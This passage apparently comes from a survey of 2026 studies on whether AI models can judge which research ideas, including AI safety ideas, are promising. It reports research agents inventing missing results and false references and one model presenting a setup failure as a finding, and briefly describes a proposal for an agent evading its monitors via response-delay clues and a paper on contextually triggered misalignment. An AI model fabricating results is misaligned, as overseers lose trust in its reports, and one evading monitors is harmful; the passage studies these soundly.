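The cost also sets a minimum for the model's chance of reaching the idea alone. Suppose the model plays without a guide and picks each answer at random according to its own probabilities. If a guided run cost K bits, the chance of following the same path and having the idea accepted is 2⁻ᴷ, which for 7.38 bits is about 1 in 167. Other paths may lead to the same idea, so

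P(reaching the idea unaided) ≥ E[2⁻ᴷ]

where E is the average over guided runs.

The targets were 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with a median of 69.9 bits, compared with 102.4 for the open model GLM 5.3. Choosing at random among Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra lowered the median to 55.8 bits, so different ideas are easy for different models.

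A figure of 69.9 bits means that the chance is at least about one in 10²¹. It could be much higher, because this lower bound counts only the paths that the guided runs took. Even a tiny chance would not mean that the model's ideas are bad. Wen, Ma and Liang point out that a model can write excellent text even though any particular passage would take thousands of bits to specify. A good researcher would also be very unlikely to come up with a particular colleague's next paper. The number of bits is therefore useful for comparing models with each other, but judging whether 70 bits is a lot would require knowing how many a human expert needs.

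### Bad taste or different taste?

A model whose proposals don't match later work may have bad taste, or it may have good taste that differs from the field's. Trehan and Chopra's test has the same ambiguity. Zhong and colleagues tried to resolve it by asking 11 reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing their source. Half of the proposals had a matching paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

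| | Papers with a match | Proposals with a match | Papers without a match | Proposals without a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 53.5 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the proposals without a match, which nobody else had pursued, are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The table supports only part of this. Reviewers thought these proposals were less likely to work than the matched ones, but rated their contribution almost the same.

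The comparison also favoured the papers, because researchers had already carried out those ideas and tend not to publish the ones that fail, whereas nobody had filtered the proposals this way. The review also wasn't fully blind in practice. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers came from an AI system, and any who expected AI proposals to fail may have marked them down.

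The results for individual models cast more doubt on matching as a measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models with the fewest matches but got the highest rating, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. Its proposals scored higher than the papers on soundness and contribution, though not on expected success. These ratings are rough, with only 16 proposals per model, but a good measure of taste should not rank the worst-reviewed model first. Llama's proposals may have matched more often because they were less specific, as Li and colleagues found with Qwen2.5.

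A low match with later research is therefore weak evidence of bad taste. The reviews are better evidence. They suggest that these mostly inexpensive models choose somewhat worse projects than researchers do, largely because the models' projects seem less likely to work. Somebody would have to carry out a sample of the unmatched proposals to find out whether the field has overlooked anything good.

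### Learning importance from citations

The combined decisions of thousands of researchers may contain a pattern that a model can learn, even if individual experts disagree about which questions matter. TastyBench uses citations to test whether models can already recognise this pattern, and Tong and colleagues trained models on it.

The training data consisted of about 720,000 pairs of papers, drawn from a pool of 2.1 million. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had significantly more citations. A model was given both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning, and chose a paper. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. In one pair, the trained model correctly chose a paper on a general training algorithm over one on generating training data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer.

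On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a much more capable model in general, got 81.6% without this training. Scoring again required the right answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The trained judge was just as accurate on papers from 2025, which came out after its training examples.

Tong and colleagues also trained a version of the judge on computer science papers alone. Its accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points in physics and 3.4 in mathematics, compared with 16.8 and 9.8 when it was trained on all fields. So some of what the judge learned applies across fields, but most of the improvement in physics and mathematics depended on examples from those fields or related ones.

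To check whether the judges were only recognising famous authors' work or fashionable topics, Tong and colleagues tested them on pairs linked to the same academic, and on other pairs with closely matched topics. The trained judges still beat the untrained models by 8 to 12 points, so author fame and topic popularity can't fully explain their advantage.

Citations have deeper problems as a measure of importance. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) repeat the objections about delay and prestige, and add that nobody deciding whether to pursue an idea can know how often it will be cited. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after a slow start. Citations also favour tools that many people can use. An experiment showing that a popular approach is a dead end might save a field years of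 work but get few citations, because nobody works on the approach any more.

The judge reads the abstracts of finished papers, which usually report the results. That makes its task easier than choosing a question before anyone knows how the study will turn out.

Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach a second model to propose ideas. The model suggested several follow-up ideas to a recent paper, the judge compared them in pairs, and the ideas that won most often earned the highest reward. After training, the model's ideas beat those from before training in 81.5% of comparisons, as decided by a majority vote of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

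However, when Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge never trained on citations, the figure was still 73%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from practice at scoring well with a language model, and training the judge on citations added only 8.5 points. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the model may mainly have learned to write proposals that other models rate highly.

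### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong and colleagues trained their judges on where studies were published. In each of eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers of prestige. Gong and colleagues reduced each article to its research question and theoretical framing, removing the methods, the results and the names of the authors and journal. The judge had to predict the article's tier, so random guessing would score 25%. This is closer to choosing a question than Tong and colleagues' test, because the judge isn't shown whether the study worked.

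The training used about 2,000 to 5,600 examples per field and cost very little. The accuracy of the best judge in each field ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. GPT-5.5 averaged 31% without this training.

In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Individually, these experts placed 36% of the articles they read in the correct tier. Their majority vote was right for 42%, excluding ties, and the best of the trained judges was right for 59%. The experts agreed moderately about which articles were better than others, but they drew the boundaries between tiers in different places, so their agreement about tiers was barely above chance, as on SnyderBench.

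Untrained models seem to have had the same trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the management articles in one tier, and six of the 11 frontier models in the main comparison never used the lowest tier. But when Gong and colleagues showed models two articles and asked which was better, GPT-5.2 chose correctly 79% of the time and GPT-4.1 76%. Training raised GPT-4.1 to 84%. The untrained models were already fairly good at recognizing what prestigious journals publish, and much of what they learned from training was where the boundaries between tiers lie. The gap between 31% and 59% therefore exaggerates the difference in judgement.

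The judges could also be relying on differences in subject matter. If the top journals in a field publish more on certain topics, a judge can predict the tier from the topic without assessing the question. Gong and colleagues argue that untrained models would do better than chance if surface features were enough. This doesn't follow, because a model may need the training examples to learn which features go with which tier.

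They also shortened the pitches to brief statements of their ideas, which is a better check on whether the judges rely on wording. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%, but a smaller version's fell from 57.5% to 33%, so the smaller judge apparently relied heavily on wording. Shortening a pitch would usually leave its topic intact, so the check can't rule out that GPT-4.1 relied on topics.

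Unlike the editors, the trained judges were more confident when they were right. On the 10% of articles where a judge was most confident, its accuracy averaged about 95% across the eight fields. A journal or funder could use the judges to sort the clear cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. But a judge's confidence is about what the field would publish, which also reflects journals' fashions and blind spots.

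Standards also change. A judge trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 got 47% on the newest ones, while the same model trained on recent articles got 58%. The judge trained on older articles put too many of the new ones in the top tier because competition had grown tougher. A new field has no long record of decisions to train on, so a judge of its questions would have to rely on what carries over from older fields.

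### Asking a question and following it through

The value of a question also depends on whether the researcher can answer it. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tests this by giving models some of its own work, including planning research projects, and marking the results against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

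The models could suggest promising research directions, but they struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. A researcher with good taste would suspect the setup first, because that explanation is mundane and easy to check.

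Newer models still had this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, and none met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Generating many ideas and having a model choose among them could make up for weak ideas, but only if the model can recognise the best one. If a model favoured its own ideas, it might pass over a better one from a person.

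*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. Three coding agents each made three attempts at every one of 13 broad computer science topics, such as computer vision or operating systems. In each attempt, the agent had to find a question, run experiments and write a paper, with only short general guidelines. The agents produced 117 papers at about nine dollars each.

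The agents chose very different kinds of questions. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote careful empirical studies in 87% of its papers. Moonshot's Kimi Code, running K2.5, proposed a new method in 79% of its papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, divided its papers almost equally between the two. Since the topics were the same, these are differences in taste in the everyday sense of a preference, but they don't yet show whether any of the preferences is good.

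An automatic reviewer that read only the finished papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, after adjusting for the conference's acceptance rate. But this reviewer was unreliable: it would have accepted 52% of a sample of human papers that the conference had rejected. When Zhang and colleagues used AI reviewers that could inspect the experiments' code and records, every agent's scores fell. The researchers then checked the papers themselves and found the following problems.

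| Agent | Results or methods don't match the records | False references | Too few experiments | Plan not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. The choice of question was a major reason. Kimi Code planned an average of 13 experiments per project, more than it could carry out, and often invented the missing results. Codex planned about six, so it rarely invented any, but many of its papers were pilot studies too small to answer their questions. Giving Codex more powerful processors did not improve its papers, which suggests that its planning was limiting their quality.

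These models date from early 2026, and later ones may fabricate less. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 research runs by eight combinations of model and software, and also found large differences in how often they made things up. But all eight shared the main patterns of failure, so choosing the system that made things up least often would not eliminate the other failures.

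Researchers also have to choose again when an experiment shows that their first idea was wrong. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on machine-learning papers with almost unlimited computation. They handled the engineering without help, and experts found their initial hypotheses cogent and interesting. But after experiments refuted those hypotheses, the agents struggled to find creative new approaches. They also had trouble recognising which criticisms from AI reviewers called for a substantial change. SnyderBench and IdeaTaste can't detect this weakness because they evaluate proposals before any of the experiments have been run.

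## Can AI systems tell which safety ideas are promising?

AI safety researchers often have to choose between ideas for making future systems safe before those systems exist, whereas political scientists can look back over decades of papers to see which questions were worth asking. In the most direct test of whether AI models can make this choice, the best model agreed with the answer key on 60% of pairs of ideas, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. This is only weak evidence that people have taste in safety research and models lack it, because the researchers often disagreed with one another before the benchmark's designers filtered their answers.

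### What makes a safety idea promising

A safety idea is promising if it would matter a lot if it worked, has a reasonable chance of working, and would still apply to later, more capable systems. One question in TASTE, Baig and colleagues' benchmark of safety proposals, shows how hard this is to judge. In it, a developer's defences against prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in, say, a web page an AI agent will read) do well on benchmarks, but after release "novel attacks get through that look nothing like the test set". The developer wants to know what research would help.

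A cautious team might collect the attacks that got through and add them to the benchmark. This would almost certainly work, but attackers would soon invent others. A more ambitious team might try to find out what kind of benchmark predicts how well a defence will work against attacks nobody has tried yet. That would be much more useful, but it may be impossible.

Suppose the cautious project has a 90% chance of working and a 20% chance of still being useful in two years, while the ambitious one has chances of 40% and 60%. Multiplying gives 18% and 24%, so the ambitious project has the better odds even before counting how much more it would be worth. A month of pilot experiments could show whether the 90% and 40% were realistic. A pilot would reveal little about the 20% and 60%, because they depend on attacks and models that don't exist yet.

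Some direct tests are also illegal. *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* gives the example of preventing models from generating child sexual abuse material. Researchers can't legally produce the material to see whether a safeguard works, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

### How TASTE works

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which one or two people work on a safety project for four months. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what question might have motivated each proposal. Baig and colleagues discarded questions that were too vague or gave away the answer, added some of their own, and ended up with 45.

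Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 short proposals for each question. AI graders and a Claude Code agent, with some human guidance, cut these to three per question, favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues thought this raised the quality but made the proposals less original. One of the 135 remaining proposals would test whether an AI agent could evade the safeguards that monitor it by noticing clues such as response delays. It would compare attacks by a model that knows only the safeguards' design with attacks by a model that has also seen records of its earlier sessions.

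Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 an idea a research trainee might pitch over lunch, and a 5 an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. Their guidelines were to judge each project on its merits, not on how closely it answered the question, and to overlook faults that were easy to fix.

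Four researchers assessed the three proposals for each question. They worked alone at first, with about 18 minutes per question, and recorded how confident they were. Then they split into two pairs, spent about 12 minutes per question discussing their disagreements, and revised their scores.

Keeping only pairs with a strongly confident preference and a gap of at least two points in the revised scores left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances reduced the total to 92.

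### How much do safety researchers agree?

Before the discussions, two researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise the overall rate of agreement. Afterwards, researchers agreed with members of the other pair 49% of the time.

The discussions seem to have made confidence more informative instead. When researchers were strongly confident after a discussion, members of the other pair agreed with them 68% of the time, compared with 59% when they were strongly confident beforehand. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the improvement probably didn't come just from cancelling out random errors. Still, each figure comes from fewer than 80 comparisons, and the differences could be due to chance.

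Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new settings. In another 21%, they weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Misreading accounted for 17%, not knowing about earlier work for 9%, and confusing text for 6%. Clearer writing and more careful reading might therefore have prevented about a quarter of the disagreements, but a larger share were about substance.

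For example, two researchers discussed a plan to check whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model's behaviour. One liked it as a simple first step. The other thought it only did what the question asked, and preferred a different proposal because of research suggesting that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

On a typical pair of proposals, one researcher's preference predicted another's 53% of the time, about as well as a coin flip. Any claim that people have taste in safety research and models lack it has to account for this. If Baig and colleagues had used unfiltered preferences as the answer key, a model that scored 53% would have matched the human experts. The estimated human accuracy of 77% applies only to pairs where a researcher was confident and saw a large difference. After discussion, researchers were strongly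 confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question.

Low agreement doesn't mean that the researchers have no taste, though. If two researchers are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This formula gives 53% agreement when each researcher is right 62% of the time. The researchers may therefore be modestly good at a hard task, or they may have firm but different views, as SnyderBench's graders perhaps did. If their views differ in this way, no single answer key could be fair to all of them. More discussion between the same people might not distinguish these possibilities, but carrying out a sample of the proposals might.

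The 77% is a rough estimate. Most pairs in the benchmark combine proposals for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer, and checked which proposal scored higher. In a shorter account of the work, they report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. One researcher set 38 of the 92 answers, and three together set 79, so the answer key mostly reflects the taste of a few people.

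### Most models were close to guessing

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Each model read the researchers' guidelines and predicted which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. It saw each pair with the motivating question shown and with it hidden, and in both orders because the order changed some models' answers. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers to get one verdict per pair. The table shows the percentage of pairs that some of the models got right. Results for same-question and different-question pairs are from the version that showed the questions, unless the heading says they were hidden.

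| | All 92 pairs | 74 pairs with different questions | 18 pairs with the same question | Same 18 pairs, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 69 | 31 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 66 | 33 | 53 |
| Grok 4.5 | 58 | 57 | 28 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 60 | 67 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 52 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 49 | 28 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 47 | 22 | 56 |
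| Researchers (estimate) | 77 | 76 | 82 | – |

A judge who guessed on all 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If 19 judges guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's top score of 60% is not much evidence of research taste. Its 69% on pairs with different questions is better evidence, because guessing would rarely produce it. But its score on those pairs fell to 61% when the questions were hidden, and many of the pairs share a proposal, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

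The scores did not follow the models' general ability. Opus 5 was among the most capable models available, but it scored lower than Haiku 4.5, a small model released nine months earlier. This could mean that research taste doesn't improve along with other abilities, but each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

The size of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain. On the full benchmark the gap is 17 points, with Fable 5 at 60% and the researchers at 77% agreement. If all errors were independent, a researcher would be right about 87% of the time and Fable 5 about 64%, which suggests a large difference in judgement. However, four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, and this 8-point gap could easily be chance in a sample that small.

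Asking models to predict another person's preference may also understate their ability. When Baig and colleagues asked models for their own opinion instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%. Someone choosing a project would normally ask for the model's own opinion, so the headline score may be too low for Opus 5. Later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, may do better.

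### What the models got wrong

Fable 5 did better when it thought for longer, getting 48% at its low effort setting and 60% at its highest. When it scored each proposal alone, it improved from 46% to 58%. No other model benefited from extra thinking in both formats, so too little thinking doesn't seem to be the main problem for most of them.

Examples of the researchers' scores and comments helped some models and harmed others. Kimi K3 rose from 59% with the guidelines alone to 66% with examples, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations were often shallow. One model based its guess of a researcher's next score on the researcher's habits of mostly giving 3s and disliking projects that relied heavily on synthetic data. A model could learn to predict someone's scores this way without learning what makes a safety project useful.

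Models did worst when the two proposals answered the same question. In 42% of these cases, they explained their choice mainly by how well each proposal answered the question, despite guidelines to judge the project itself, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Hiding the question removed this bias and raised the average accuracy of five leading models on these pairs from 29% to 47%, which is still no better than chance.

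In the prompt-injection case, a model with this bias might favour a plan to test the defences against newer attacks, because that answers the developer's question most directly. A researcher might prefer a project on whether any fixed set of attacks can show that a defence is safe. Researchers sometimes marked a proposal down for following its question too literally, which may be why so many models scored below 50% on these pairs, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure. People usually want an AI assistant to answer the question they asked, but this is a weakness in a research adviser, because a badly framed question will lead it to recommend the wrong project.

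Baig and colleagues also asked the models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. Fable 5's judgments of importance had a correlation of 0.75 with its own overall preferences (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), but only 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. Opus 4.8's judgments of novelty had a correlation of 0.51 with the researchers' preferences and almost none with its own. Opus 4.8 could apparently recognise the newer ideas that researchers tended to prefer, but it gave novelty almost no weight when choosing between proposals.

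Opus 4.8 may not have been wrong to do so. When Baig and colleagues had Opus 4.6 write the proposals, they told it that novelty has no value in itself and that it should aim for impact. If the researchers favoured new ideas for their own sake, a model with better judgement would score lower for disagreeing with them. TASTE can't detect this because nobody carried out the proposals, and even if someone had, the results might not show which ones would matter for future systems.

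TASTE is also a better test of telling weak proposals from decent ones than of finding the best. Only eight of the 50 proposals in the benchmark got a 4 or 5 from the researcher who set the answer. A project leader usually chooses among several plausible projects, and that choice may depend on details that don't fit in 250 words. The ten researchers who took part sometimes judged work outside their specialties, and more senior researchers might disagree with them.

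In an earlier trial, in December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with a different AI system, picked two, and entered them alongside human proposals in a real selection meeting for the Fellows Program. The people choosing the projects did not notice that an AI system had written the two proposals. They ranked one last and the other 37th out of 74. The better one was competitive with ordinary human proposals, but the researchers had chosen it from a list of 40, so the trial doesn't show that the AI system could have found it alone.

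### Judging arguments instead of projects

Models seem to be better at judging whether an argument is sound than at telling which safety ideas are promising. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) describes three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't readily settle. The main one, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains 560 short texts that defend a position in areas such as philosophy and AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Models rate these counterarguments and are scored on how closely their ratings match those of experts.

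A text might include the claim that very capable AI systems would resist being shut down, and someone might object that current chatbots rarely do. The objection could be true but barely weaken the claim, which is about more capable systems. The experts therefore rate several qualities of an argument separately, including whether it is correct, how strong it is, and whether it addresses a central part of the text.

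According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts don't agree perfectly with one another.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest is split equally between ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent, and DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Many of these concern an AI system that has to make a decision while interacting with copies of itself. With a ceiling of 85 on LMCA and 100 on the others, the highest realistic score is

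0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026, Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (±2.1). DTBench can't account for much of the remaining gap between the best models and the ceiling, since scores on it were already close to the maximum. Overall index scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

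Opus 5 therefore led the index while scoring close to chance on the main version of TASTE. The scores use different scales, so 73.6 isn't directly comparable with 51%. Differences between the tasks could also explain some of the contrast. A judge can assess an argument mostly from its text, whereas the value of a research proposal depends on how the experiments turn out and what later systems are like. LMCA also has a more uniform answer key, because one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments using a detailed set of criteria.

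This suggests that a model might be useful for finding flaws in the argument for a project, though it would miss some, even if people shouldn't let it decide which project to fund. In METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

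### Which experiments would make the case?

Once researchers have chosen an idea and found a first result, they need to decide which further experiments would convince a sceptic. *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested whether models can do this, using four recent alignment papers. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each paper into separate findings and removed everything except the main one. Models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments, and Opus 4.8 checked whether any matched the experiments it had removed. A proposal counted as a match only if it varied the same factor or constructed the same control, but it didn't have to predict the right result.

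How many hidden experiments the models found depended heavily on the paper. With 64 proposals each, they together found all eight from one paper, ten of twelve from another, seven of nine from a third, and only two of seven from *Conditional Misalignment*. The differences between models were smaller. With 64 proposals, GPT-5.4 did best on the most predictable paper and GPT-5.5 did best on the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model than Fable 5, matched or beat Fable 5 on all four.

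*Conditional Misalignment* mainly showed that a model can learn to behave badly only in certain contexts. The researchers trained models on harmless recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish. The models appeared well behaved in standard tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. The five experiments that no model proposed were about inoculation prompting. In this method, developers instruct a model to behave badly while training it on bad examples, so that it will behave well without the instruction. The paper showed that a model trained this way could pass the usual safety tests and still behave badly in certain contexts.

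These were arguably the most useful experiments for a developer, because they revealed a hidden weakness in a method for making models safer. The models' own suggestions were sensible but stayed closer to the original finding. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, proposed having someone search for the trigger without seeing the training data. When the test showed models one of the inoculation experiments, they sometimes proposed the most similar remaining one, but in 35 runs they never proposed either of the two that required a larger step.

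Failing to predict a published experiment isn't necessarily a mistake, and the instructions to predict missing controls and analyses may have steered models away from looking for connections to other techniques. The test, with four papers and four runs per condition, is too small to establish which model plans best. The study also originally reported, incorrectly, that two models had memorised one of the papers. A commenter pointed out that Claude Haiku 4.5 was released before that paper existed, and the study's author acknowledged using the wrong training cutoff dates. Neither thinks memorisation explains the results.

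GPT-5.5 recovered an average of 8.8 of the 12 hidden experiments in its best case, but that took 64 proposals. With only four proposals, it recovered 2.5. A researcher with limited computing time would still have to decide which of the 64 were worth running, and TASTE suggests that most models would be unreliable at helping with that choice.

Models may also choose the wrong way to measure success. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 could solve some difficult software tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

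The November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI systems, a task that depends even more on this kind of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to delegate the design of safety tests, though it would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of their colleagues' ideas METR researchers find useful.

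## Do AI systems' research judgements stay the same when circumstances change?

On short questions about research, the most consistent AI models of 2026 give much the same answer regardless of the order of the options. Their answers change more when somebody states an opinion, and during long investigations agents often ignore their own results. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so asking several of them protects against error less than one might expect. No published test seems to have measured whether an agent applies the same standards at the start and end of a long project.

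### Changing the order or the wording

Trehan and Chopra showed eight models 80 pairs of possible next steps for projects in 19 machine-learning papers, each pair in both orders. The paper's authors had recommended one step in each pair. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each outcome.

| Model | Authors' direction both times | Other direction both times | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
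| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 23.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5 | 30.0 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 26.2 | 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.0 | 36.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| Coin-flipper | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

These models are about a year old or older, and with only 80 pairs the margins of error reach 11 points. Still, every model switched much less often than it would have by choosing at random, and in a fair number of pairs each one consistently preferred a direction the authors had not recommended.

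Such a preference can be reasonable. One project trained a model to propose research ideas and used a second agent to carry them out. The agent completed over 90% of them, but the training had pushed the model towards simple ideas. The researchers wanted to improve the agent, and GPT-OSS 120B favoured this too because complex ideas failed more often. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 90% good enough and favoured fixing the training instead.

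Some of the steady disagreement is probably luck. If a model has firm preferences on some pairs and guesses on the rest, it will switch on half of the guessed pairs and disagree both times by chance on a quarter of them. GPT-5.2 Pro switched on 12.5% of pairs, so on this assumption it guessed on 25%, and luck explains about 6 of its 30 points of steady disagreement. For Haiku 4.5, luck could explain 14 of 21 points.

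Trehan and Chopra then changed the prompt and repeated all 169 cases of steady disagreement. The models kept their preference in 81% of cases when the question was reworded, 73% without the line calling the model a research assistant, and 67% without the project's goal. When a model did not keep its preference, its choice usually began to depend on the order of the options. It seldom switched to the authors' direction.

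By the same calculation as before, about 36% of the 169 cases were lucky guesses. If the new prompts had no effect and the models guessed again on those pairs, 73% of the preferences would survive, which is close to the average of the three results. So the changes in wording may have made little difference. Removing the goal had the largest effect, and the two Gemini models kept only about half of their preferences without it. But a model should be sensitive to a project's goal, because the goal is a good reason to prefer one next step to another.

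Models also gave different answers when asked the same question again. In a pilot that offered three options per question, Trehan and Chopra asked each question three times at the setting that minimises randomness. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer every time on 91% of the questions, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on only 46%. Some of the switching in the main test may therefore not have been caused by the order.

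It isn't clear how steady people would be, because the ten participants who answered questions about 23 of the pairs each saw a pair in only one order. Most of them had a bachelor's degree and a few years' experience. They chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. The eight models would have chosen it between 55% and 76% of the time if they had been shown each pair once in a random order, so their preferences don't look unusual on this rough comparison.

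Baig and colleagues used TASTE, their benchmark of safety proposals, to separate the effect of the proposals' order from ordinary variation in models' answers. Each model gives a probability that a researcher preferred one proposal to the other. The table shows the average change in this probability, in percentage points, when they swapped the order of the proposals and when they repeated the question unchanged.

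| Model | Proposals swapped | Same order, asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 | 16 |

Swapping the order of the proposals changed Fable 5's and Kimi K3's answers no more than asking the same question again did. Opus 4.6 gave nearly the same probability when asked again, but its answer changed by 10 points after a swap, so the order must have influenced it. A 25-point shift can turn a 60% preference for one proposal into a 65% preference for the other.

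Newer Claude models were steadier, moving by 4 to 7 points after a swap, compared with 8 to 11 for older ones. Across all 19 models, those that moved less tended to score higher on the benchmark (a correlation of −0.46), but with so few models this is barely distinguishable from no relationship. Opus 5 was among the steadiest but scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

Anyone using a model to compare proposals can deal with the order effect by asking in both orders and averaging the results. Knowing what else to vary is harder. Baig and colleagues, for example, did not notice that the motivating question was distracting the models until they read the models' explanations.

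### Do the answers fit together?

A model can give the same answer every time and still contradict itself across questions. ACCoRD, one of the three tests in Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index, looks for such contradictions. It asks one copy of a model for the probability of some claim A, and another copy for the probability that A and B are both true. Since A is true whenever both are, the answers must satisfy

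P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

For example, A might be the claim that a monitoring system will catch most sabotage by next year's AI agents, and B the claim that developers will not train those agents to evade it. If a model gives A alone a 40% probability and A and B together 55%, at least one answer is wrong, and a researcher can tell this without waiting a year for the outcome. People make this mistake too, because extra detail can make a story sound more plausible.

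The index uses 567 checks of 18 types, and Cooper and colleagues approved each check by hand. In each one, the model gives probabilities or a ranking by preference. A perfectly consistent model would score 100, and random answers would score 0. In August 2026 the best models were still well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would reach it. Opus 5's lead on the whole index is only weak evidence about its consistency, since ACCoRD makes up only a fifth of the index.

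Larger models are not always more consistent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) compared the probabilities that language models assign to logically related sentences. Smaller models were more likely to follow the logical rule that a broad consequence should get a higher probability than the specific fact that implies it. The paper warns against concluding that larger models reason worse, because consistency on one rule can fall while other abilities improve.

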